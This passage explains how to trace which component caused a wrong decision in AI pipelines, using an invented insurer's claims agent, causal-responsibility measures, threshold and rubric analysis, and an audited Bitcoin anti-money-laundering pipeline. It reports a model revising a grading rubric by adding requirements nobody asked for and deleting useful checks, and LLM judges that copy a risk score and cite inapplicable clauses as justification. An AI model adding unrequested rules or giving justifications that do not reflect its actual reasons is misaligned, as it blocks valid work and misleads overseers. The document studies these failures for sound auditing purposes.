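The investigator can deal with this by repeating the calculation for every plausible answer. Suppose two experts agree that the documents in claim C are genuine, but one would score them 0.90 and the other 0.85. Correcting the score alone to 0.90 gives a total of 0.61, and the claim goes to review, but correcting it to 0.85 gives 0.585, and the agent still refuses. The document model is therefore a but-for cause of the refusal according to one expert but not the other. For non-payment, the result is the same with either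 score, and with any other correct score of at least 0.68. Similarly, when a log lacks a component's output, Chaughule and colleagues calculate the component's responsibility for every value that fits the rest of the log and report the range.

Claim B is a harder case. If the plausibility score should have been 0.50 instead of 0.45, as one expert might think, the total would have been 0.80 and the agent would have paid. The amount model would then be a but-for cause of the review. Whether the fault lies in a verdict or in the rule depends on this difference of 0.05, which can't be settled from the record and perhaps not at all.

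### Causes and faults

A component can cause a wrong outcome without being at fault. Suppose the insurer had given the judge last year's policy, which did exclude claim A. The judge would have read the text correctly, and its verdict would still be a but-for cause of the refusal. The fault would lie with whoever supplied the old text.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that equations alone cannot determine what counts as a cause, and adds assumptions about what is normal. Either a correct verdict from the judge or a higher score from the amount model would have prevented the refusal of claim A. The assumptions about normality help explain why people would blame the judge's error, which departed from what should have happened, and not the model's score of 0.70, which was correct.

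Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which also depends on what someone knew. They define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility across the situations the person considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows who. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

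The same calculation applies to an engineer who releases a new prompt for the judge. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that it will make the judge misread the clause and cause a refusal like that of claim A, with a responsibility of 1. Her degree of blame is then 0.1. But if she should have run a test that would have made her almost certain of the problem, her degree of blame is close to 1 when judged by what she should have known. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ on which state of knowledge counts. Their measures also leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, so they do not settle moral responsibility.

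### A debugging procedure

An investigator can combine these methods into a procedure for a decision that someone believes to be wrong.

1. **Replay the stored verdicts.** If the result differs from the recorded tier, the error lies in the software or in a human override.
2. **Define the event.** She should write down the right outcome and treat anything else as the event to explain. For claim C that is "not paid", because explaining only "refused" would let her stop after one correction, with the claim still in review.
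3. **Check the inputs.** If a page is missing or the policy text is out of date, she restores the right input and calls the affected components again, several times if their answers vary.
4. **Establish the correct verdicts.** An expert should answer each component's question without seeing what the component answered. The record should show who the expert was and how certain the answer is.
5. **Correct the smallest possible set.** She tries each wrong verdict alone, then pairs, until the outcome is right. In claim A this leads to the judge, and in claim C to the judge and the document model together.
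6. **Examine the rule and thresholds if no set works.** In claim B there is nothing to correct among the verdicts, so the error must be in how the agent combined them or where the insurer drew the line.
7. **Look inside the component.** If it records its intermediate steps, she may be able to find the one that failed.
8. **Find other affected decisions, make the repair and add a test.**

*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows what a component would have to record for the seventh step. Its data-analysis agent builds a graph while it works, with separate connections for calculating a value, stating what the value means and drawing a conclusion. If the insurer's amount model worked this way, an investigator could see whether it had added up the receipts wrongly, mistaken the purchase price for the repair cost, or drawn a bad conclusion from correct figures. The program ensures that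 every statement about a value refers to a value that exists, but not that the statement is true.

To find other affected decisions, the insurer can search its records for the same model version, prompt version and policy clause. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) traced the effects of defects in a similar way, for benchmarks that test agents with simulated tools. After confirming that a tool was defective, they followed the evaluation code to find which test results depended on data the tool should have written. One tool adds mobile data to a phone line. According to its description, the line must be active, but someone had disabled the check, so the tool also worked on suspended lines.

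None of that benchmark's reference solutions triggered the defect, so repeating them would never have revealed it. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 sequences of actions that did trigger it. The benchmark's evaluator accepted the defective tool's result every time and rejected the repaired tool's result. An insurer could make the same mistake by using past decisions as the expected results for its tests. A test based on the original outcome of claim A, for example, would reject a judge that had learned to read the policy correctly.

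A regression test checks that a repaired error does not return. For claim A, the insurer stores the claim form and the policy text with the correct answer, c = 1, and calls the judge several times after every change of model or prompt. The test also needs claims that the policy excludes, since a judge that always answered yes would otherwise pass. A separate replay test applies the combining rule to correct verdicts and checks whether the resulting tier is correct. Claim B fails this test until the insurer changes the rule or the threshold.

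The tests should check verdicts as well as tiers. If engineers repair the judge first, claim C moves from refusal to review, which is still wrong, so a test of the tier alone would not show that the repair had worked. The insurer can also use the three claims to test the program that looks for causes. The program should return the judge for claim A, no verdict for claim B, and both the judge and the document model for the non-payment of claim C.

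## Thresholds and combining rules as sources of error

A threshold error is a wrong outcome that occurs when every verdict is right but the organisation has set the threshold in the wrong place. Claim B looks like one, because all three of its verdicts were correct but its total of 0.79 was just below the payment threshold of 0.80.

The combining rule can produce the same kind of error. If the insurer moved 0.02 of the weight from the amount to coverage, claim B would score 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.32 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.45 = 0.801, and the agent would pay it. Lowering the payment threshold to 0.79 would have the same result. The record of claim B gives no reason to prefer either repair. The new weights would raise the total of every covered claim with a plausibility score below 1, whereas the new threshold would affect only claims that score between 0.79 and 0.80.

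### The cost of a lower threshold

Suppose the insurer has stored 40 claims with totals from 0.79 up to, but not including, 0.80. Claims handlers reviewed all of them and found that 25 deserved payment and 15 did not. With a threshold of 0.79, the agent would have paid all 40, so the insurer would have saved 40 reviews and made 15 wrong payments. If a review costs r and a wrong payment costs w, the lower threshold saves money only if

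15w < 40r, or w < 2.67r

Lowering the threshold saves money only if a wrong payment costs less than about 2.7 reviews, or about $80 at $30 a review. That might be realistic for a freezer of spoiled food, but not for a claim as large as claim B, so the insurer might do better to lower the threshold for small claims only.

The calculation assumes that review catches every bad claim. If the handlers would have paid three of the 15 by mistake, the lower threshold adds only 12 wrong payments, and the limit rises to 3.3 reviews. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, includes errors that remain after review in the cost of review. Because 40 claims is a small sample, the true share of bad claims in this range could plausibly be between 24% and 53%, which puts the limit between 1.9 and 4.1 reviews.

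DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the general rule. If an agent's answer is right with probability q, acting on it costs (1 − q)w on average, while passing the case to a human always costs r. Acting is cheaper when

q > 1 − r/w

For the 40 claims, q is 25/40 = 0.625, and 1 − r/w equals 0.625 when w is 2.67r, the same limit as before. But the insurer cannot use 1 − r/w directly as its payment threshold, because the total s is not a probability. Only 62.5% of the claims that scored about 0.79 deserved payment.

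The ratio of the two costs varies between uses. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, sets the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of a missed error, so a missed error costs about as much as 1.6 reviews. If the insurer's costs had the same ratio, the insurer should lower its threshold to 0.79.

One claim therefore cannot show that a threshold is wrong. Unless the scores separate good claims from bad ones perfectly, every threshold puts some claims on the wrong side, and the best one may still send claim B to review. The choice of threshold also depends on values, because the two kinds of error harm different parties. A wrong payment costs the insurer money, while a needless review makes an honest customer wait, and r includes that wait only if the insurer decides to count it.

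The insurer also should not lower the threshold just because the customer in claim B complained. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* describes a procedure in which an organisation chooses a threshold using one set of cases, tests it on another, and may not relax it after seeing the test errors.

### Thresholds that nobody set

Some agents decide when to ask a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of human decisions on matters such as loans and hotel bookings. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, then let it act or escalate to a human. They estimated each model's threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. For two models the estimate exceeded 100%, so those models would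 usually escalate even when their prediction was certain to be right.

When an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold should be 75%. Stating this cost ratio in the prompt raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 64.7% to 75.8%, and also letting it reason more raised the share to 87.1%. These models are no longer new, but an investigator would have the same problem with newer ones. She cannot look up a threshold that exists only in a model's behaviour, and it may change when the insurer switches models. If the model returned a probability and ordinary code compared it with a recorded threshold, she could look up that threshold.

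### Rules that require every check to pass

A combining rule may require a yes on every item of a checklist instead of adding up a weighted total. *Bounded Loops* (2026) gives a short proof that adding items to such a list cannot increase the number of wrong acceptances or reduce the number of wrong rejections. Any bad case that passes the longer list must also have passed the shorter one, and any good case that failed the shorter list also fails the longer one.

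Wrong rejections can add up quickly. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of correct cases. If the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of correct cases pass all ten, although no single check looks bad. If the errors never fell on the same case, 50% would pass, and if they always did, 95% would.

Asgari and colleagues studied rubrics, the lists of criteria that LLM judges use to grade written work. In their main task, an agent inspects a company's cloud systems and reports security weaknesses. The researchers invented 12 such systems and prepared 72 reports, of which 24 were correct and 48 had one flaw, such as a missed or fabricated finding. They repeated the main tests on two public collections with human labels: 146 summaries of conversations (SummEdits) and 160 responses based on source texts (RAGTruth).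 Each label marked only whether a text should pass. The judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, with Sonnet as the default.

| What varied | What stayed the same | Correct security reports that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the checks | Sonnet as judge | 95.8% with six hand-written checks; 4.2% with twelve checks by Opus |
| Judge | Hand-written checks | 95.8% to 100% |
| Judge | Opus's checks | 0% to 4.2% |
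| Judge | Pass only at the top score on a scale from 1 to 5 | Haiku 12.5%; Sonnet 56.2%; Opus 79.2% |
| Combining rule | A second list by Opus, applied to 108 reports | 5.6% if every check must pass; 69.4% if one may fail |

Across the experiment, changing the content moved the pass rate of correct reports from 2% with eight of Opus's checks to 100% with no checks. Without checks, however, Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a finding.

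Nearly all the model-written checks that failed correct reports required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. The judge correctly answered that a report contained no such recommendation. As in claim B, a better judge would not have helped, because the outcome was wrong even though every verdict was right.

The top-score results show that the same threshold can be a different standard for each judge, since Haiku gives a 5 much less often than Opus does. The last row of the table shows how much the combining rule matters, since three rounds of rewording the same list left the pass rate at 5.6%. But the more lenient rule also passes any flawed report that only one check had failed.

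The high pass rate of the hand-written checks is weaker evidence than the results on RAGTruth, which is human-labelled, because Asgari and colleagues wrote the checks for flaws they had planted. The checks caught none of the omissions when reports left out a weakness the researchers had not planned for. On RAGTruth, the judge passed 80.6% of faithful responses when it gave a plain verdict, but 41.2% when all of ten general checks had to pass. Requiring all ten raised the share of unfaithful responses it caught only from 88.1% to 95.0%. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful responses.

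Accuracy can hide this strictness when most of the reports are flawed. The second list by Opus caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. Its accuracy is 52% if half the reports are flawed and 89% if nine in ten are, as in many test sets that developers build by planting errors.

Extra checks can make a model reject valid cases even if every case meets them. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, had models decide whether earlier conversations supported a note that an agent wanted to store. They then told the models to check four additional details, all known to be true. The share of valid notes that Gemma accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, and Llama's share fell from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

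### Dividing a failure among the checks

When a case fails several checks, counting each failure in full would exaggerate its importance. Asgari and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the outcome among the checks, and this value has a very simple form when a rule requires every check to pass.

Let F be the set of checks that a case failed, and |F| the number of checks in it. We add all the checks in random order to an empty checklist, which every case passes. The outcome changes to a failure when we add the first member of F, and adding more checks after that changes nothing. Each member of F is equally likely to come first, so each gets a share of 1/|F|. The checks that the case passed get 0.

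Suppose the insurer replaces its weighted total with four checks: authentic documents, coverage, a plausible amount and a photograph of the damage, which the policy does not require. An expert has decided which of six claims deserve payment.

| Claim | Deserves payment? | Failed checks | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Documents | 1 |
| 2 | No | Documents, amount | 1/2 |
| 3 | No | Coverage, amount, photograph | 1/3 |
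| 4 | Yes | Photograph | 1 |
| 5 | Yes | Amount, photograph | 1/2 |
| 6 | Yes | None | None |

A check's catch credit is the sum of its shares in the bad claims, and its false-fail blame is the sum of its shares in the good ones. A check has a unique catch if it is the only check that a bad claim failed.

| Check | Catch credit | False-fail blame | Unique catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
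| Coverage | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Amount | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Photograph | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0 |

The credits add up to the three bad claims caught, and the blame adds up to the two good claims that failed. Deleting the documents check would let claim 1 through. Deleting the photograph check would get claim 4 paid without letting any bad claim through, but claim 5 would still fail on its amount.

The shares change whenever the list changes. The insurer could delete any one of the last three checks without missing a bad claim, but if it deleted all three, claim 3 would get through. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the shares after every change. They also warn that a check with no credit may guard against a flaw that is absent from the labelled cases.

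A share identifies the check that failed a case, but doesn't show whether that check's answer was wrong. In claim 4 the answer "no photograph" is correct, and the fault lies in requiring a photograph. In claim 5 the amount model may have made a mistake, and only an expert's answer to the same question can settle whether it did.

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) uses a simpler method, counting the responses that would have passed except for one criterion. There are 12, and the same criterion accounts for five of them. Unlike the Shapley shares, this count leaves out every response with several failures.

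### Letting a model revise the checklist

Developers often ask a model to review a rubric for gaps and ambiguities. When Opus reviewed the hand-written security checks this way for four rounds, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. Opus had added requirements, especially for advice on how to fix each weakness.

In a further test, Asgari and colleagues used 36 labelled reports to improve Opus's second list, which raised its pass rate for correct reports from 5.6% to over 80%. The improved list included a general check for omissions. Opus later judged this check too vague and deleted it for most of the systems, and the share of unplanned omissions that the list caught fell from 100% to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in the other. Across all revisions of the security checks, the models deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had a unique catch and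 only two had any false-fail blame.

The best protection combined two rules. One used the labelled reports to block revisers from deleting a check that was the only one to catch a bad report, or adding a check that wrongly failed correct ones. The other froze every check that came from a person or from labelled examples. Together they kept nine of ten series of revisions within five points of their starting quality. All the judges and revisers were Claude models, and each comparison used only 24 to 36 correct security reports, so the large drops are more convincing than small differences between methods. To help an investigator, the record should include who or what wrote each check.

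### Thresholds in the wording of a policy

An LLM judge that answers yes or no also applies a threshold, set partly by the wording of its instructions. A policy that prohibits "any violation" is stricter than one that prohibits "clear and significant violations". In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether judges respond to such differences and ignore rewording that does not change the meaning. They had four small models judge whether an agent had behaved safely, on 200 to 500 recorded runs per model. Three people had to agree that a rewritten policy meant the same as the original. Repeating identical prompts changed between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdicts, and they subtracted this variation from the effect of rewriting.

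When Weng and colleagues switched AI judges from a strict to a lenient policy, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost always from unsafe to safe, as they should. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning should have had no effect, but it changed some verdicts too. Moving the exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond normal variation, and restructuring sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The meaningful changes had several times the effect of the meaningless ones, so Weng and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the judges' responses to the two as comparable in strength. Even so, when they turned the verdicts into safety scores, the rewrites moved 2.9% to 7.4% of items across a pass-or-fail line.

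Between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear cases under policies with the same meaning. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no effect of rewriting beyond its normal variation, yet 31% of its changed verdicts were of this kind. Those changes may be noise, because the 31%, unlike the effect of rewriting, includes variation between identical runs.

If an editor at the insurer tidies up the judge's instructions, some coverage verdicts may change even though the register of thresholds does not. The insurer should therefore treat every edit as a new prompt version and rerun its regression tests.

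### Why decisions near a threshold are least reliable

A small change in a score changes the outcome only if the score is close to a threshold. Suppose each claim's total in the claims pipeline varies between runs, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03. A claim with an average total of 0.79 would then reach the payment threshold of 0.80 in 37% of runs, while a claim with an average of 0.89 would fall below it in about 0.1% of runs.

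Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* how the position of a pass mark affects accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten facts, and Zhu knew which facts each answer contained because he had constructed the answers. In the 180 answers with readable results, 4.7% of the individual verdicts were wrong. One answer about refrigerators contained five of the facts, but the judge credited it with six, including an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. This error changes the result only if the pass mark is six, in which case the answer passes when it should fail.

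The judge's pass-or-fail decisions were correct for 96.1% of answers at a pass mark of four facts, 92.8% at five, 90.0% at six and 91.7% at seven. The average answer contained about 5.5 facts, so accuracy was lowest where many answers were close to the pass mark. When the judge erred, it almost always accepted a fact that was absent from the answer, which led to wrong passes rather than wrong fails.

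Test theory, the statistics of exams, has an index that reflects the same effect:

Φ(λ) = average of (μ − λ)² / average of (X − λ)²

Here λ is the pass mark as a proportion, X is the observed proportion of facts in an answer, and μ is the expected proportion over all the facts the test could have included. If the pass mark is far from most scores, both distances are large, the random part of X matters little, and the ratio is close to 1. If the pass mark is in the middle of the scores, the random part makes up more of the denominator and the ratio falls. In Zhu's data, the ratio was 0.741, 0.600, 0.516 and 0.608 at the four pass marks.

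The index is not the probability of a correct decision. Even with a perfect scorer, the index would be only 0.54 to 0.68 on the same answers, because it includes error from the choice of these ten facts rather than others. Zhu used a single judge and did not measure how often that judge was wrong at each distance from the pass mark.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text and answers yes if the probability of yes reaches 0.5. On two sets of yes-or-no questions, its probabilities were calibrated, so when it gave "yes" a probability of 70%, for example, "yes" was right about 70% of the time. Its verdicts were therefore least reliable near the threshold, where either answer was about equally likely to be right.

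A score far from the threshold can still be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors about which Jev was most confident and found that 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated them, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Averaging scores from repeated calls to the same judge reduces random variation, but it does not correct a judge that is consistently too strict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) concludes from a study of essay scoring that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

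### What a margin adds to a tier

Claim B and a claim with a total of 0.61 both end in review, but claim B was 0.01 short of payment and the other was 0.01 above refusal. This difference appears in their margins but not in their tier. The insurer can also use the margins to predict how many outcomes a change of threshold would affect, as with the 40 claims between 0.79 and 0.80.

Verdicts without scores can make weak evidence look strong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that LLM judges often chose a winner between two answers even when their own average scores for the answers hardly differed. Repeating the comparison changed the verdict in 13.6% of cases on average. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an identical rerun changed 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts, although the overall score was stable. That result comes from one benchmark and one pair of models, but it means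 a list of individual failures may need checking with a second run before anyone acts on it.

Margins can mislead when a yes-or-no verdict has a large weight. Claim A missed the review threshold by only 0.01, but the judge's error had taken 0.30 off its correct total of 0.89. A claim with a perfect total of 1.00 has a margin of 0.20, yet it would fall to 0.70 and go to review if the judge changed its answer to no. The insurer should therefore record, next to the margin, whether changing any single yes-or-no verdict would have changed the tier.

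### A new model under an old threshold

Suppose the insurer installs a new document model that gives every claim an authenticity score 0.04 lower than before. Each claim's total falls by 0.02, so claims that would have scored between 0.80 and 0.82 now go to review. This has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.82. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove a matching result for probabilities: if a model overestimates its chance of being right by a constant amount, the effective threshold falls by that amount.

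To find the problem, the insurer has to run the new model on stored documents and compare its scores with the old ones. Replaying old decisions would not reveal it, because the stored scores came from the old model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change that comparing the scores can reveal.

| Change | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Scores rise or fall together, and the order of cases stays the same | Recalibrate |
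| Order | Some cases overtake others | Score the cases again with the new model |
| Resolution | Most cases get the same score | Do not use the new model |

One study compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of 348 research proposals. The new version of Qwen was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals in the main pool the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. The model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the failure.

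Zhang and Yang classify the change in Qwen as mainly a shift of origin, but 37% of its top 30% also changed. A uniform shift cannot change which items rank highest, although ties and ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the difference. Converting old scores to new ones with a single formula corrected the average but removed less than 8% of the differences for individual proposals. If the insurer adjusts its threshold after an update, it may pay the same share of claims as before, but to different customers.

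To find such changes before they affect decisions, Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 calls on a fixed set of cases, including some of known quality. They set the limits for this test after seeing much of their data, but the test then gave the expected diagnosis for two more pairs of models.

The insurer should count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately in any such test. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) reports what happened when GPT-6.1 Sol replaced Gemini 3 Flash in a program that checks agents' work against a rubric. There was no clear difference in F1, a measure that gives both kinds of error equal weight, but the new model made about 92 fewer wrong acceptances and 155 more wrong rejections in each pass through the test set. With a change like this, an insurer would make fewer wrong payments but would refuse or hold for review more claims from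 honest customers.

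## Two ways of finding the responsible component, tested

To find which component produced an outcome, an investigator can change a recorded output and recompute the decision, or give a language model the transcript of the run and ask which step went wrong. Recomputation requires a record of each component's output and a reusable rule for combining the outputs. Transcript reading requires only text, so it also works for agents that choose their own steps. Researchers have tested both methods, but on different systems.

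### The money-laundering pipeline

Chaughule and colleagues tested recomputation on their Bitcoin pipeline. The transactions come from Elliptic++, a public collection in which the features are anonymous, so the judge sees numbers without knowing what they measure. Each case passes through five components:

1. **The investigator**, an LLM agent, gathers evidence about the transaction and its neighbours with a limited number of tool calls.
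2. **The compliance agent** retrieves clauses from six regulatory documents. A program removes any quotation that does not match the retrieved text.
3. **The LLM judge** reads the evidence, the clauses and a risk score for the transaction, and gives a verdict.
4. **The gate**, another language-model check, cancels a flag if the cited clauses do not support it. It sees the clauses but not what happened in the transaction.
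5. **The wallet rule** flags the case if a linked wallet has a score of 0.90 or more, whatever the judge and the gate concluded.

Of the 120 test cases, 80 are lawful transactions and 40 are harder cases linked to wallets that the collection labels illicit. Only eight of these 40 transactions are themselves illicit, because a wallet gets the label if it took part in even one illicit transaction.

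### Three layers of attribution

Layer 1 of the audit applies the but-for test and the degree of responsibility to a single run, using the neutral replacement values described earlier.

Layer 2 uses the Shapley value to divide the credit for an outcome. The judge and the gate may answer differently when called again, so the calculation uses the probability of a flag instead of a yes or no from one run. Chaughule and colleagues gathered the evidence for each case once and then called the judge on it five times.

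Credit in this layer can be negative. Suppose the judge flags a lawful transaction, the gate cancels the flag, and the wallet rule does not apply. If we switch on the judge first, it raises the outcome from 0 to 1 and the gate then returns it to 0. If we switch on the gate first, neither changes the outcome. Averaged over both orders, the judge gets +1/2 and the gate −1/2. The outcome is the same as if neither component existed, so we could not tell from the outcome alone that they had acted.

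Layer 3 traces how a score from an earlier model reaches the decision. The judge reads the transaction's risk score in its prompt, and the rules also compare it with 0.70 when they decide whether to file a suspicious activity report. Let Y(r, j) be the probability of the outcome when the rules read the score r and the judge reads the score j. For a change in the score from 0.1 to 0.9, the effects are

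direct effect = Y(0.9, 0.1) − Y(0.1, 0.1)

mediated effect = Y(0.1, 0.9) − Y(0.1, 0.1)

total effect = Y(0.9, 0.9) − Y(0.1, 0.1)

The rules and the judge normally read the same score, so a researcher who can only observe the system has to make assumptions to estimate Y(0.9, 0.1). Chaughule and colleagues could run the pipeline and give each a different score.

The direct and mediated effects need not add up to the total effect. A report requires both a score of at least 0.70 and a regulatory rule that matches the clauses the judge cites. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the direct effect on reports was 0.32. The mediated effect was 0, because no report is possible while the rules receive a score of 0.1. The total effect was 0.41, and the remaining 0.09 arises only when both the rules and the judge receive the high score, because the judge then cites somewhat different clauses.

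### Which component flagged the cases

Once the judge received its full prompt, Layer 2 gave these results for the event "flagged":

| Cases | Probability of a flag | Wallet rule | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 0.587 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 lawful controls | 0.493 | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 wallet-linked cases | 0.775 | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The wallet rule's credit equals about 94% of the overall probability of a flag. The judge gets credit only on lawful transactions, where every flag is a false alarm, and the gate cancels most of those flags. Across all 120 cases, the 95% intervals are 0.47 to 0.64 for the rule, 0.09 to 0.15 for the judge and −0.12 to −0.06 for the gate. The intervals don't overlap, so the order of the three is clear for this pipeline.

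A large credit does not mean that the rule was right. The rule fires on only four of the eight illicit transactions, and the judge flags none of them. In an average pass through the 120 cases, the pipeline flags about 70, of which only those four are illicit. Chaughule and colleagues also ran the pipeline on 74 new cases that did not overlap with the wallet model's training data. It flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions (46%) and 18 of 48 lawful ones (38%), a difference that could be due to chance. All of these flags came from the wallet rule.

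The credits also depended on how much of its prompt the judge received. The 4,000-token limit described earlier left the judge without a verdict in 70% of cases. Under that limit, its credit was indistinguishable from zero, and the gate's credit changed from −0.087 to +0.095. An auditor who had seen only those runs would have reported that the judge did nothing and that the gate helped to cause the flags. Her report would have been correct for the pipeline as it ran, but she could not have learned from the credits that the prompts were too long.

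### A judge that copies a score

To find out whether the judge used the evidence, Chaughule and colleagues tested it without the gate and the wallet rule. They showed it the same evidence twice, once with an invented risk score of 0.10 and once with 0.90. They used Bitcoin transactions and also written cases with readable facts. The written cases came in a violating and a lawful version that differed only in the decisive details. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model flagged a case at the higher score.

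| Judge | Readable cases, original prompt | Readable cases, neutral prompt | Bitcoin, original prompt | Bitcoin, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The models followed the score partly because the original prompt told the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier derived from it. When the neutral prompt described the score as an uncertain estimate, most of the models relied more on readable facts. This helped less with Bitcoin, where Llama 70B still followed the score every time and Qwen 14B scored zero only because it never flagged anything. Following a reasonably good detector makes sense when the other features are unreadable. But the pipeline's own judge, Llama 8B with the original prompt, also followed the score in 96% of calls when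 it contradicted a clear written case. All four models are now old, and newer ones may be less likely to follow a misleading score.

In a separate test on 24 Bitcoin transactions, Llama 8B failed in a different way under each condition. It never returned a valid verdict with room for 2,048 tokens, and it copied the score with room for 8,192. When Chaughule and colleagues removed the score from the prompt, the model flagged 89% of illicit transactions and 87% of lawful ones.

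Little of this copying affected the outcome in the complete pipeline. Llama 8B flagged none of the 120 cases when the score in its prompt was 0.1 or 0.3, and all of them when it was 0.7 or 0.9. But the probability of a final flag rose by only 0.037, because the gate cancelled most of the judge's flags and the wallet rule decided the rest. Until somebody removes the gate, an insurer that measures only outcomes could miss a judge that ignores the evidence.

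Hiding the score from the judge did not make its verdicts independent of the score. Qwen 14B flagged 72% of lawful transactions with a high hidden score and 37% of those with a low one. The investigator that gathered its evidence had seen the score, and the number of wallet lookups and tool errors, for instance, helped to predict whether a transaction had a high score. At the invented insurer, hiding the authenticity score from the judge would not be enough if an agent that knew the score had selected the judge's documents.

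### Quotations from clauses that do not apply

The judge's written justification was no better evidence of what had decided a case. Chaughule and colleagues kept the facts of the readable cases but replaced the clauses with ones about other kinds of violation. With the score hidden, Llama 8B still flagged 90% of the violations, compared with 100% when the clauses fitted. In 50 of its 123 flags under the wrong clauses, it quoted one of those clauses word for word as the basis. Llama 70B did so in 103 of 138, so the larger model was no better at checking relevance. All these quotations passed the pipeline's citation check, which only looks for the quoted words in the retrieved text.

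Only Qwen 14B with the neutral prompt depended much on the clauses, and the share of violations it flagged fell from 99% to 41% when the clauses did not fit. The team wrote these cases, and no compliance officer reviewed them. Several of the violations paraphrase the clauses they break, so the cases test whether a model detects an obvious mismatch, not whether it can reason about the law.

Two published systems similarly use separate components for writing and deciding. In RiskTagger, the program described earlier that grades cryptocurrency addresses, a fixed mapping sets the label. OCR-APT uses a graph model to pick out suspicious computer activity and an LLM to write an attack report. When Chaughule and colleagues gave the LLM all 26 candidate groups of events from one data set, it reported every one as an attack, although 18 were harmless. It did so again after they removed the alert wording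 and asked explicitly whether the activity was malicious. The graph model therefore decides what is reported as an attack. These were small tests that used a local Llama 8B model rather than the developers' models, and only the Bitcoin pipeline received a full audit.

### What follows from the design alone

Some of these results would hold for any data. If a pipeline flags a case whenever the judge or the wallet rule flags it, and the judge never does, the judge's credit must be zero. In the original runs, the server cut off the judge's prompts and the judge never flagged a wallet-linked case, so Chaughule and colleagues do not treat the rule's full credit there as a finding about the judge. The zeros for wallet-linked cases in the credit table follow for the same reason. The experimental finding is that the judge did not flag those cases even with its full prompt.

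The design also determines two of the Layer 3 results. The rule that sets the final flag does not use the transaction score, so the direct effect on flags is zero. The mediated effect on reports is zero because of the 0.70 threshold.

Chaughule and colleagues also built a version in which a report requires both a supported flag from the judge and a signal from the wallet rule. In this version, the two components always get equal credit for a report because neither can produce one alone. The gate gets no credit for whether a human sees the case, because unsupported flags also go to a human.

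In another variant, the wallet rule could also clear a flag if every linked wallet scored below 0.50. This changed the outcome of only one case, but the clearing rule received a credit of −1/6 in eight combinations of case and model in which the gate had already rejected every flag. The credit comes from one of the six orders in which the judge, the gate and the clearing rule can be switched on. In that order, the clearing rule comes after the judge but before the gate, so it cancels the flag. In the other five, it does nothing. Layer 1 gives the clearing rule no responsibility because the gate acted first in the actual run.

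An auditor should work out such consequences before running experiments. The invented insurer, for example, can show without an experiment that its agent never pays a claim with c = 0, but it needs one to find out how often the judge wrongly answers no, or whether that answer depends on the authenticity score.

### Asking a model to read the transcript

Transcript reading became a research topic of its own in 2025. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems of LLM agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The decisive step is the earliest one that, if corrected and followed only by correct steps, would have turned the failure into a success.

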